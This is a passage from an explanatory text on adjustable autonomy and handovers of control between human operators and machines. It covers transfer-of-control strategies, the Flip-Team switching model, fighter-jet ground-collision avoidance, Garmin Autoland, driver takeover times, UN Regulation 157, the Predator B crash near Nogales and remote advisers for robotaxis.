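Many decisions can wait seconds or minutes, so a robot can ask its operator first, but it needs a plan in case the operator does not answer. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) proposes a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence that gives each person or machine a limited time to decide and passes the decision on if they have not made it. The sequence can also include changes to the team's arrangements, such as postponing a meeting to allow more time for an answer.

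For example, the ground robot might have to choose between two tracks. One strategy is to give the operator 20 seconds and then let the robot choose. Suppose that the operator picks the right track 95% of the time and the robot 80% of the time. The operator answers within the limit on 75% of occasions, after 8 seconds on average. (All these numbers are invented.) The chance of a right choice is

0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.91

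and the average delay is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 20 = 11 seconds. If a right choice is worth 100 points and each second of delay costs half a point, asking first is worth about 86 points and choosing at once is worth 80. If each second costs 2 points, perhaps because the robot is standing in the open, asking first is worth only 69. The better decision-maker should not always get the decision.

A robot that needs a decision from its operator can wait for a set time and then act on its own, with a time limit the operator agrees to before the mission. This is a compromise between always requiring the operator to decide, which would leave the robot stuck whenever the operator was asleep or out of contact, and letting the robot ask once and then act, which could ignore an operator who needed slightly longer to answer.

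Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, suggest that the same methods could govern today's software agents, which must decide when to act, ask or return control. They warn that repeated requests for approval burden people, and that handing someone a decision does not help if they lack the context, time or expertise to make it. In the example, an operator who answered quickly without looking at the tracks might do worse than the robot.

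### Flip-Team

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) offers a way to calculate when control should pass between human and robot. In its model, Flip-Team, only one agent has control at a time, and both try to minimise the same total cost.

Suppose the machine has control. Let D be the future cost that the team would save if the human had control instead. Taking over costs the human h, for instance in effort and attention, and arranging a handover costs the machine a. If the human tries to override without the machine's agreement, the override actually happens with probability p, but the team pays h either way. If both agree to a handover, it always happens. Compared with leaving the machine in control, the costs are:

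| Choice | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Wait | 0 |
| Human tries to override | h − pD |
| Both agree to hand over | h + a − D |

The machine could also offer a handover that the human does not take up, but this costs a and achieves nothing.

Comparing the rows in pairs shows when each choice is preferable. An override is at least as good as waiting if pD ≥ h, which means D ≥ h/p. An agreed handover is at least as good as waiting if D ≥ h + a. An override is at least as good as an agreed handover if h − pD ≤ h + a − D, which simplifies to D ≤ a/(1 − p).

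An override can therefore be the best choice only if D lies between h/p and a/(1 − p). Such a D exists only if h/p ≤ a/(1 − p). Multiplying out gives h(1 − p) ≤ ap, and so

p ≥ p* = h/(h + a)

Below p*, the human is so unlikely to complete an override that the team should either wait or pay for an agreed handover.

Banik and Hovakimyan use h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, which makes p* = 0.6. If p = 0.7, the team should wait when D is below 0.43, override when D is between 0.43 and 0.67, and agree on a handover when D is above 0.67. If p = 0.3, an override is never the best choice, and the team should switch from waiting to an agreed handover at D = 0.5.

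The rule printed in the paper gives the same answers for p = 0.7 but not for p = 0.3. According to the paper's explanation, the machine keeps control as long as D is below h/p, which is 1.0 when p = 0.3. At D = 0.8, the machine would therefore keep control even though an agreed handover would reduce the loss by 0.3. The formula's layout also allows a second reading, in which the machine hands over control once D exceeds a/(1 − p), or about 0.29. This reading can also lead to the worse choice, because at D = 0.4 the machine would hand over control at a net loss of 0.1.

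The proof in an earlier paper, *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025), explains the discrepancy. It looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of actions that neither agent can improve on by changing only its own. It compares waiting with an override, but never with an agreed handover, which requires both agents to change at once. At p = 0.3 and D = 0.8, an attempted override would add 0.06 to the cost and an unanswered offer from the machine would add 0.2, so neither agent has a reason to move first. Waiting is therefore an equilibrium, even though the team could do better. A program can easily correct this by comparing all the costs in the table directly.

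Banik and Hovakimyan tested Flip-Team on a simulated drone that had to descend to a set altitude. The simulated human controlled the drone more effectively but at a higher cost than the machine. They set p to 0.3 at the start, 0.7 in the middle and 0.4 near the end, and averaged the results over 1,000 random starting positions:

| Strategy | Total cost | Switches | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
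| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Human always in control | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Machine always in control | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human takes over when the error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

Flip-Team's cost was 6% lower than the human's and 11% lower than the machine's. The paper's conclusion reports reductions of 35% and 47%, which do not match these results. The paper also attributes the last strategy's poor result to unnecessary switching, but that strategy switched about half as often as Flip-Team, so switching at the wrong moments seems a more likely explanation.

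The paper is also inconsistent about the early part of the flight, where p was 0.3. It reports that if the machine had control, the best policy was for the human to keep trying to override, but its own threshold of 0.6 rules this out.

The simulation involved no people, and the simulated flight lasted three seconds. A real operator could hardly take control and give it back in that time. The results show that a planned switching rule can beat some simple alternatives when all the costs and probabilities are known, but they don't show that the method would help a real team.

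Estimating p for a real operator would be difficult. Banik and Hovakimyan propose counting how often the operator overrides when the machine has control and has not offered a handover. But an operator may leave a robot alone because it is doing well. Counting those occasions would make an attentive operator with a good robot look like someone who never intervenes, and the software might then send needless alerts.

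Flip-Team also gives the human a form of final authority, because the machine can take control from the human only if the human agrees. An operator who fainted would therefore keep control indefinitely, even if switching would be far better. The model can improve the timing of cooperation when both agents are able to act, but emergencies in which the human cannot respond need a different rule.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

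Fighter pilots can fly into the ground after losing consciousness in a tight turn. According to AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, they can also do so while awake, if they lose their sense of which way is up, fixate on a target, or have too much to do. Ground collisions have accounted for about half of all F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) gives the same share of deaths but puts the share of aircraft losses at 26%, without specifying the type of aircraft.

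The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses satellite positioning and a digital terrain map to predict the aircraft's path. It takes over when the predicted path touches the terrain profile. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the system abruptly rolls the aircraft upright, then pulls up at about 5 G, five times the force of gravity, until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

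Inagaki and Sheridan recommend this kind of waiting, where the system acts at the last instant. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a system that intervened early would keep interrupting normal flying. A warning would have to come earlier, and it would not help an unconscious pilot.

The Air Force began installing the system across its F-16 fleet in 2013 and introduced it on the F-35 in 2019. Air Force Reserve Command describes one recovery in service that a pilot from the squadron witnessed. An early count in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* credited the system with saving four pilots. It is still in use. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows technicians working on its components at a base in New Mexico in March 2026.

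Public accounts concentrate on when the system acts, so it is harder to establish from them whether the pilot can cancel a recovery once it has begun. An override would not help an unconscious pilot. A pilot fixated on a target might cancel a recovery that was needed, which favours hard protection. But if the system's map or position data were wrong, an alert pilot would need to be able to stop a violent manoeuvre. A last-instant recovery leaves the pilot almost no time to tell these cases apart, so an override would be most useful against errors that the pilot already suspected.

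### Emergency landing systems

Small aircraft often carry one pilot and passengers who cannot fly the plane. Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, designed its Autoland system in case the pilot becomes incapacitated. The system chooses an airport, flies there, announces the emergency by radio, lands and shuts down the engines. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the system gained its first certification in May 2020 and is now available on more than 15 aircraft models.

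Anyone on board can start Autoland by pressing a button, and it can also start by itself. It then waits before taking control, for up to 10 seconds after a button press and for two minutes after an automatic start (UK Civil Aviation Authority, 2024). This delay lets the pilot cancel an accidental activation. After an automatic start, it works like a short transfer-of-control strategy, in which the pilot has two minutes to decide and the machine takes over if the pilot does nothing.

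Some aircraft intervene in steps before Autoland takes over. *Hands off*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), describes a system that nudges the controls if the aircraft banks too steeply or flies too fast or too slowly. If the pilot fights the nudges for a while, as a disoriented pilot might, the autopilot levels the aircraft. If the pilot does not switch off the autopilot, Autoland begins the landing. The system thus gains authority as evidence grows that the pilot is in trouble, which is easier to justify than giving it full control at once based on one sign.

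The pilot can cancel Autoland at any time by pressing the autopilot button or the red disconnect button on the control yoke. The system does not check whether the person pressing either one is fit to fly. A passenger could press one by mistake, so the screen then shows how to restart the system. A confused pilot could also cancel a landing that was going well, and would then have authority over the aircraft without being able to fly it safely. Garmin accepts this risk to leave a healthy pilot in command.

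Garmin's Emergency Autoland was first used in service on 20 December 2025, in a different emergency from the one its designers mainly had in mind. According to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), a twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when the cabin lost pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks and remained conscious throughout the flight. The system engaged automatically because of the low cabin pressure, chose an airport near Denver and landed the aircraft there.

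The operating company, Buffalo River Aviation, said that the pilots had chosen to leave the system engaged and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, and did not know why the pressure had failed. The company also cited the system's "all-or-nothing" function. The pilots could leave it engaged or cancel it, but could not easily take over only some of its tasks. Treating the flight path and the radio as separate resources might have let them keep the automatic landing and make all the radio calls themselves.

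The radio messages did cause confusion. The system repeatedly broadcast "pilot incapacitation", and the tower controller described the aircraft as having no radio. Another pilot heard a crew member on the emergency frequency, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, but the crew member reported the loss of pressure only a couple of times. The system had inferred the pilots' condition from the cabin pressure and announced the inference as a fact. It would have been more accurate to announce that an automatic landing was in progress and that the pilots' condition was unknown, and controllers could still have cleared the runway.

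According to Daleo, this was still the only recorded real activation as of October 2026. It shows that the system can land in difficult conditions, but one success is little evidence of how often the system would fail. The activation also did not test a rescue of an incapacitated pilot. The account of the pilots' reasons comes from their employer, and AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* reports that the FAA opened an investigation.

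The differences between the two systems follow largely from the time available:

| | Auto GCAS | Autoland |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what can start it | The software | The software, the pilot or a passenger |
| Time for the pilot to act first | Until the last instant before a recovery is needed | Up to 10 seconds, or 2 minutes after an automatic start |
| How long the machine needs control | Until the aircraft clears the terrain | Until the aircraft has landed and stopped |
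| Who can override it | Unclear from public accounts | Whoever presses the autopilot or disconnect button |
| Use in service | Several pilots saved | One landing, with two conscious pilots |

An override is more valuable in Autoland because the system flies long enough that a pilot may recover or notice a fault. This long period of control also makes responsibility harder to settle. IFATCA's *ATM Consideration* (2026), a working paper from the international federation of air traffic controllers, asks who is responsible for an aircraft's path and safety when decisions move from controllers on the ground to systems on board. The company said the King Air's pilots had used their emergency command authority, so by its account they were still in command while the machine flew. That reasoning would not work for an unconscious pilot, who could neither approve nor cancel the machine's choices.

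## Handing authority over

Deciding that authority should change hands does not complete the change. The agent that had control may let go too early, or the other may not realise that it now has control. A handover, meaning any transfer of authority from one agent to the other, has seven steps if designers leave nothing out:

1. One agent detects that authority needs to change.
2. It signals this to the other agent.
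3. The receiver builds up a picture of the situation.
4. A person or a program checks that the receiver is ready.
5. Authority passes to the receiver.
6. Both agents confirm who has it.
7. If nobody accepts it, a fallback begins.

In a planned handover, both agents know in advance when it will happen, such as when a self-driving car has to leave the motorway. In a requested handover, one agent runs into a problem and asks the other to take control. In a forced handover, one agent takes or drops control without waiting for the other. For example, an operator may grab the joystick, or an autopilot may disconnect because the aircraft is flying too fast. In a silent handover, the other agent gets no sign that anything has changed.

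| Step | Planned | Requested | Forced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the need | In advance | When the problem appears | By one agent | By one agent or neither |
| Signal it | Early | At once | During or after the transfer | Omitted |
| Build a picture | Before the transfer | Before it, if there is time | After it | Only when something looks wrong |
| Check readiness | Yes | Yes, in a good design | Omitted | Omitted |
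| Transfer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confirm | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Omitted |
| Fallback if nobody accepts | Yes | Yes, in a good design | Usually omitted | Omitted |

A handover can be both forced and silent, as when an autopilot disconnects without an alarm. Some forced handovers are necessary, because a driver about to hit a child should not have to wait for the software to release control. But the receiver must then complete the skipped steps while already in control.

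### How long drivers take

Most measurements of handovers come from research on cars. In a typical experiment, software drives while the participant reads or watches a video. The car then issues a takeover request, a signal that the driver must take control, and the researchers time the response.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines 129 studies containing 520 mean or median takeover times. These times run from the request to take over, or from the event that made a takeover necessary, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports that they average 2.72 seconds and range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

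The longest times do not show that some people need 20 seconds to take hold of a steering wheel. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment with an average of 19.8 seconds in which the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. An earlier review that they cite found the same pattern over shorter periods:

| Time the car allowed | Average takeover time | Share of the time used |
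|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 38% |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 51% |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 45% |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 43% |

Drivers who had more time to take over took longer to do so. Takeover time therefore depends partly on how fast people can respond and partly on how fast they think they need to. Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates the two.

A meta-analysis of how quickly drivers take over from automated cars compared conditions within studies, compared results across studies, and then combined both approaches in one statistical model. In all three analyses, drivers took over faster in urgent situations and when the request used sound or vibration. They were slower if they had been holding a device or doing a visual task. Age had no consistent effect.

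Drivers also took over faster if they had already done so in the same experiment. On real roads, a driver may go weeks without a request, so averages that include practised participants probably underestimate how long a first takeover would take. Bainbridge's problem of lost practice therefore also applies to the handover itself.

Takeover times have been shorter in real cars. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded. But these were test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so their times are weak evidence of how quickly somebody watching a film would take over.

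A car travelling at 100 km/h covers 27.8 metres a second. The measured times translate into these distances:

| Measurement | Time | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers' test drivers, average | 1.14 s | 32 m |
| The 129 studies, average | 2.72 s | 76 m |
| Older drivers who had been reading, in one experiment | 4.33 s | 120 m |
| Slowest average, with a 60-second countdown | 19.79 s | 550 m |

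A car can safely cover 120 metres during a handover if its software keeps steering and braking until the driver takes over. If the software stops controlling the car as soon as it asks the driver to take over, the car travels that whole distance with nobody in control.

In their slides *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) also warn that individual drivers could take much longer than the average, and describe collisions as outliers in the distribution. In the experiment with older drivers, the average was 4.33 seconds and the standard deviation was 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, which is often used for data with a long tail of slow responses, about 42% would take longer than the average, about 5% more than 7.8 seconds, and roughly 1 in 80 more than 10 seconds.

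Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and conclude that giving drivers more time to take over helps only up to a point. Takeovers go better when drivers have some time to spare, but get worse if the request comes far too early, partly because drivers may treat it as a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long the particular driver will need in the current situation and add a buffer. They consider this promising but say it needs further research. Takeover times vary so much between drivers that predicting them individually is hard.

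The car cannot choose how far ahead it will detect a problem, but it can give the driver more time by driving more slowly. If it detects a blocked lane 150 metres ahead, the driver has 5.4 seconds before reaching it at 100 km/h and 9 seconds at 60 km/h.

### Hands on the wheel

Liang and colleagues point out that researchers disagree about when manual driving begins. Some count from when the driver's hands return to the wheel, though a driver can touch the wheel without knowing what is happening. Others count from the first deliberate input, usually defined as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of its travel. Liang and colleagues use the second definition because the time people take to return their hands to the wheel hardly changes between situations, and the movement may be mostly reflex.

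Even the second definition shows only that the driver has done something. If a startled driver turned the wheel 2 degrees in the wrong direction, the experiment would record a fast takeover. Zhang and colleagues analysed takeover times but not how well people drove afterwards.

More recent work measures these separately. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) put drivers through nine simulated takeovers, combining three levels of traffic with three distracting tasks. It recorded the drivers' reaction times, their opinions of their own performance, and objective measures of their driving. It then related these to the drivers' situation awareness and spare mental capacity.

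*Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (2026), which studies reminders that combine scent and sound, notes that earlier studies found quick responses accompanied by poorer steering or speed control. A designer who tried only to reduce takeover time might therefore make takeovers worse, for instance by using an alarm so frightening that people swerve. The paper also warns that long periods of automated driving can make people sleepier, especially on monotonous roads. Short experiments may not last long enough to show this effect.

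A handover is complete only when the driver understands the situation and can keep the car steady. Sensors can check the driver's hands easily and eyes fairly well. Attempts to predict situation awareness from physiological signals showed that understanding is much harder to measure, so a car must rely on indirect signs to determine whether its driver is ready.

### The UN rules for automated lane keeping

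*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) legally requires most of the seven steps. It covers systems that control a car's steering and speed for long periods on roads that have a barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The amended version raised the maximum speed for these systems from 60 km/h to 130 km/h. The regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties (United Nations, 2020).

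When the system reaches its limits, it must issue a takeover request (a "transition demand" in the regulation). The request must include a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. Any other activity on the car's own screens must stop at once. The system keeps driving, and within 4 seconds it must make the request more insistent.

If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car makes a fallback stop, or "minimum risk manoeuvre". The manoeuvre can start no earlier than 10 seconds after the request, unless there is a severe failure. The car switches on its hazard lights and normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s². It should stop in the safest place it can reach, which may be its current lane if it cannot change lanes.

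For an event that the system knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. At 100 km/h, the car travels 278 metres in 10 seconds. Braking from that speed at 4 m/s² takes another 96 metres:

27.8² / (2 × 4) ≈ 96

A car that did not slow down earlier would have to issue the takeover request at least 374 metres before the exit. When something unexpected happens, such as a load falling off a lorry, the system must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. If a collision is imminent, the system must brake or swerve without relying on the driver.

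The system also has to check that the driver is available before any handover is necessary. It must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, each within the past 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, and after 15 seconds of warning it must issue a takeover request. If a driver lost consciousness just after passing these checks, the car could drive for 30 seconds before the warning began, 15 more during the warning, and at least 10 after the request. At 100 km/h, it would cover about 1.5 kilometres before it began to stop. This delay is tolerable only because the regulation requires the software to drive safely throughout.

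When a driver responds by taking hold of the wheel, the system may switch off only if the driver also seems attentive. Looking at the rear-view mirrors or mainly at the road ahead is enough. A driver could meet both the grip and gaze requirements and still be unaware of a motorcycle in the next lane.

Drivers can also take control without a request by pressing a button, steering firmly enough, or braking harder than the system while holding the wheel. Once the system is off, the car may not switch automatically to a lesser mode that still steers or controls the speed continuously. This prevents a common form of mode confusion, in which the driver is unsure how much the car is still doing.

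The regulation's introduction says that the driver can override the system at any time, but the detailed rules contain exceptions. The system may weaken or ignore a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. During an emergency manoeuvre, it may also delay switching off until the danger has passed. The driver can therefore pre-empt the system's steering except during these brief periods of hard protection, when the software may be wrong about the danger.

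GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) records a UK proposal from May 2026 to change "override" to "deactivate" in the introduction. The new wording would better match the button that drivers have. But saying that drivers can deactivate the system "at any time" would still be slightly too strong, because deactivation may be delayed in emergencies.

### The trouble with "conditional" automation

Carmakers widely use a scale of driving automation published by SAE International, an engineering society. At level 2, the driver must watch the road all the time. At level 3, called "conditional" automation, the driver may do other things but must take over when the car signals them to.

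According to the summary by Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues (2019) in *Special issue on shared and cooperative control*, Inagaki and Sheridan's *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition* argues that the definition of this category creates risks for both drivers and manufacturers. The paper also derives the best design for the takeover request, and concludes that a level 3 car with such a request should never be called simply "conditional".

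The difficulty lies in the seventh step, the fallback. Suppose a car asks for help and the driver does not respond. If the car then stops controlling itself, its safety depends on a person whom the manufacturer has allowed to stop watching the road. If the car can always bring itself to a safe stop, its safety does not depend on the driver, although the word "conditional" suggests that it does. A buyer cannot tell from the word which kind of car they have.

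A driver still contributes to safety when the car can stop by itself, because a fallback stop is much worse than a successful takeover. A car standing in a motorway lane is in danger from the traffic behind it. This is a good reason to keep asking the driver to take over, but it does not justify the category's label, because drivers still need to know what will happen if they fail to respond.

Regulation 157 offers a better answer because it specifies when the car asks the driver to take over, how long the driver has to respond, and what the car does next. Meeting these requirements removes much of the ambiguity, whatever the manufacturer calls the car. But responsibility remains unsettled, since the regulation does not specify how much of the blame belongs to the driver if, for example, they take 11 seconds to respond and a lorry hits the braking car.

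### The 2026 rules for automated driving systems

Regulation 157 covers one kind of motorway system. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted rules that *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The forum adopted the same rules under two international agreements because different countries belong to each. The version under the older agreement is UN Regulation 185.

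These rules set fewer fixed tests and, according to the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group, rely more on a documented argument that the system is safe, the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring of cars on the road (account reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, 2026). This suits systems too varied for one set of tests, but it leaves more of the handover's design to the manufacturer than a rule such as "no earlier than 10 seconds" would.

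The global rules for self-driving cars were not yet in force in early December 2026. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expected them to take effect in January 2027. Regulation 157 followed the same timetable when it was adopted in June 2020 and took effect the next January.

Some questions about handovers were still open shortly before the vote. The drafting group's May 2026 work list (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) includes how drivers deactivate a system and how a car switches from automated driving to driver assistance. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework. The FIA, the international motoring federation, wants a clear definition of the "fallback user", the person who must take over on request, and does not want responsibility to pass to that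 person while the system is driving.

### The Predator B crash near Nogales

A handover can also fail when the person stays the same and only the controls change. On 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone was patrolling the border at night for US Customs and Border Protection. It crashed near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house, but injured nobody. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) attributes the crash to a transfer between two control consoles.

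The consoles stood in the same ground station and looked almost identical. The pilot normally flew the drone from console 1, while a Border Patrol agent worked its camera from console 2. Each had a "condition lever" whose function depended on which console was flying the drone:

| Lever position | On the console flying the drone | On console 2 when working the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Fuel flows to the engine | Camera iris opens |
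| Middle | Fuel stops and the engine shuts down | Iris setting locks |
| Back | Propeller blades turn edge-on to the wind | Iris closes |

The camera operator usually left the lever in the middle. That was harmless until console 2 took over the flying.

During the flight, console 1 froze. The checklist required the pilot to match console 2's levers to console 1's before switching, which meant pushing the condition lever forward. The pilot did not use the checklist and later told investigators of being in a "hurry", according to Aviation Accident Summaries' *Aviation Accident Summary CHI06MA121*. When control passed to console 2, its lever commanded the fuel valve to close, and the engine stopped.

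The transfer worked as designed, but nothing checked that console 2 was ready to receive control. The pilot noticed that the drone was losing height but could not tell why. Console 2 was not showing the usual engine data on its main flight display, and the system used the same warning tone for every fault. The pilot thought console 2 might have frozen too. Recorded data later showed that it was working, and the NTSB believed a quick diagnosis would have allowed the pilot to restart the engine.

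Instead, the pilot and a technician shut down the ground transmitter. They expected the drone to follow its "lost-link" plan, climbing to 15,000 feet and flying a set route until the ground station could contact it again. This second handover, from the pilot to the drone's software, failed for a similar reason. The software began the route, but the plan required a working engine, and the software could neither open the fuel valve nor restart the engine by itself. The drone had also switched off its other connection, a satellite link, to save its battery. It soon sank below the line of sight of the ground station's antenna.

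The official cause was the pilot's failure to follow the checklist, together with the absence of an instructor. The pilot had just 27 hours on the Predator B and was allowed to fly it only with an instructor in the room, but the instructor was in another building. Training records listed handover procedures among the exercises the pilot had not completed. The pilot had far more experience with the earlier Predator A, whose consoles had no such lever to match.

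The NTSB also listed repeated console failures, poor maintenance procedures and weak supervision as contributing factors. The consoles had frozen nine times in three months, including twice on the day of the accident before take-off. Operators could therefore be expected to switch consoles, and a design that shut down the engine whenever somebody skipped one checklist item was likely to cause an accident eventually. In 2004, the crew of a similar Coast Guard drone had accidentally cut off its fuel while changing positions, but restarted the engine.

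After the crash, engineers proposed blocking the transfer whenever the levers on the two consoles were in different positions. The machine would then check the levers, so the pilot would not have to remember to. This would have prevented the accident, but the block needs an exception or a quick way to match the levers, because a pilot whose console has frozen may have little time. In 2007, the NTSB could not judge the change because Customs and Border Protection and the manufacturer had not released the details it needed.

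### Remote staff for robotaxis

A robotaxi has no driver to answer a takeover request, so any human help has to come from outside the car. Remote staff can act as advisers or drivers. An adviser answers a question, such as whether a road is closed, and the car's software works out how to move. A remote driver steers and brakes the car through a data link.

*Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of remotely operated ground robots, describes a continuum from direct driving, through systems in which the robot can prevent or adjust the operator's commands, to supervision of a robot that drives itself. Companies may use the term "remote operator" for people at either end, so one cannot tell from the job title who has authority over the steering.

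Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has described its remote staff as advisers. By its account, they supply information when the car requests it, but the car's software keeps control of the steering and brakes and need not follow their answers.

Advice can still determine what the car does, because a car requests help when its software is uncertain and so has little basis for rejecting the reply. Forbes reported in 2024 that a Waymo car had gone through a red light after a remote worker wrongly told it to proceed, and that a moped rider entering the junction fell. Although the worker did not control the car directly, responsibility for such a mistake depends on what the worker could see and how much time they had, as well as on who or what was controlling the car.

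Delay affects remote drivers and remote advisers differently. If video takes a quarter of a second to reach a driver and commands take the same time to return, a car at 30 km/h moves about 4 metres in that half-second, and a car at 100 km/h moves about 14, not counting the driver's reaction time. A car that needs advice can usually wait in a safe place, so the same delay hardly matters. But the advice can go out of date, because a lane that was clear when the adviser looked at the picture may not be clear when the car moves.

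Remote staff also start with no knowledge of the car's situation. A driver in the seat has at least felt the car turn and may have glanced at the traffic, but someone who has just answered a call from another car has done neither. Feng and colleagues also note that the feedback remote operators receive is incomplete as well as delayed. Takeover times measured in driving simulators are therefore probably too short to apply to remote driving.

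One adviser can serve many cars as long as they need help at different times. For example, if a company had 1,000 cars that each needed help every two hours, its advisers would get 500 requests an hour. If each request took 30 seconds to answer, that would keep about four advisers busy. With ten advisers, cars would rarely wait long.

Now suppose that a power cut turns off the traffic lights, and each car sends the advisers a question after every five minutes of driving. The ten advisers together can answer at most 1,200 questions an hour, so each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer only once every 50 minutes. It drives for five of those minutes and spends nearly all the rest waiting, so about 900 cars are stopped in the road at any moment.

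On 20 December 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco left many traffic lights dark, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions. Waymo later said that its cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. The power cut produced so many requests at once that replies came late, which added to the congestion.

As in the dust storm example, these failures are correlated, because a single event makes many cars need help at once and there are too few advisers to answer them all. Hiring enough advisers for the worst hour would leave most of them idle the rest of the time, so reducing the number of questions is usually better. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively. A company can also tell its cars to park before they reach the affected streets, so that those still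 waiting for an answer do not block a junction or an ambulance.

If a car crashes while a remote driver is in control, investigators need to know what the driver saw, when each command reached the car and whether the software changed it. After the Nogales crash, in which the pilot was flying the aircraft by remote control, investigators needed recorded data to show that console 2 was still working and that its lever was in the wrong position.

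### Returning control to the machine

Handing control back to software can cause problems, even though software does not tire and reacts within a fraction of a second. The software may lack information about what the person did while in control, as happened when the Ressac drone returned to automatic flight. It may also continue a plan that the person has made obsolete.

| What may have changed | How the software can find out |
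|---|---|
| Position, speed, fuel and damage | Its own sensors, if they kept working |
| Levers, valves and modes | By reading every setting again before it takes control |
| Goals that the person reached, dropped or added | By asking, or by proposing a plan for the person to confirm |
| The reason the person took over | By asking, because sensors may show nothing unusual |
| Who may now interrupt whom | From a record of authority that both agents can see |

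The reason for the takeover is the easiest thing to overlook when control returns to the robot. Suppose an operator uses a joystick to steer a ground robot around soft mud that its cameras cannot distinguish from firm soil. If the operator hands back control without telling the robot about the mud, it may return by the shortest route and sink. A short on-screen question, such as "Should the robot avoid this area?", would be enough to prevent this.

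Outdated instructions can be as dangerous as missing ones. The NTSB found that one Predator B pilot had set the altitude for the lost-link plan at take-off and had not raised it after flying into an area that required a higher one. If the link had failed there, the software would have taken control and followed a plan whose altitude was too low for the area. Mercier and colleagues' ground robot avoided this problem by updating its plan while the operator was driving. A designer can also add a check that compares the stored plan with the machine's current position and prompts the operator to correct any mismatch while the link still works.

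Under Regulation 157, a car can take control only if the driver deliberately activates the system, is in the seat with the belt fastened, and is available to take over again. The road and weather must be suitable, the system's data recorder must be working, and the system must have found no failure that affects its safe operation. After a fallback stop, the driver has to restart the engine before using the system again.

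These conditions all describe the present, not what the driver did or why. That is mostly enough to keep a car in its lane, because the right steering depends on where the lane and the other vehicles are now. A robot on a mission needs more information, because its next action also depends on which tasks are already done.

Handing control back to the automation also needs confirmation. The law firm Sidley notes that the draft global rules for automated driving require immediate feedback on whether an attempt to activate a feature has succeeded. Without it, a driver could press the button and let go of the wheel when the system hasn't taken over steering.

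## Analysing the human and the machine as one system

A driver who lets go of the wheel before automated driving has started may be doing what worked on every other day, while the software may have declined to take over for a sensible reason, such as heavy rain. Separate tests of the driver and the software could easily miss this combination, and cases like it support the view of Tessier and Dehais that designers should consider the human-machine system as a whole. They state this view only briefly. Spelled out, the argument runs:

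1. The operator and the software act on the same physical process.
2. Each acts on information or assumptions about the other.
3. If these are wrong or incomplete, the process can reach a dangerous state although neither agent has malfunctioned.
4. Testing each agent alone cannot rule out such states.
5. Designers therefore have to analyse the two together.

### Where the argument can fail

The two agents can affect the same process through different controls. At Nagoya, the crew and the autopilot moved different parts of the tail, but both changed the aircraft's pitch. A remote adviser who only answers a robotaxi's questions affects the process less directly, but a wrong answer can still send the car through a red light. The limits of the process are harder to define, because the weather, other traffic and the employer's staffing also affect what happens.

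Software has no beliefs in the ordinary sense, but the argument only requires that it rest on an assumption about the operator. Even a program that stores nothing about the operator meets this condition, because leaving the operator out is an assumption. Ressac's software received no signal when the safety pilot took over, so it continued to treat the flight as automatic.

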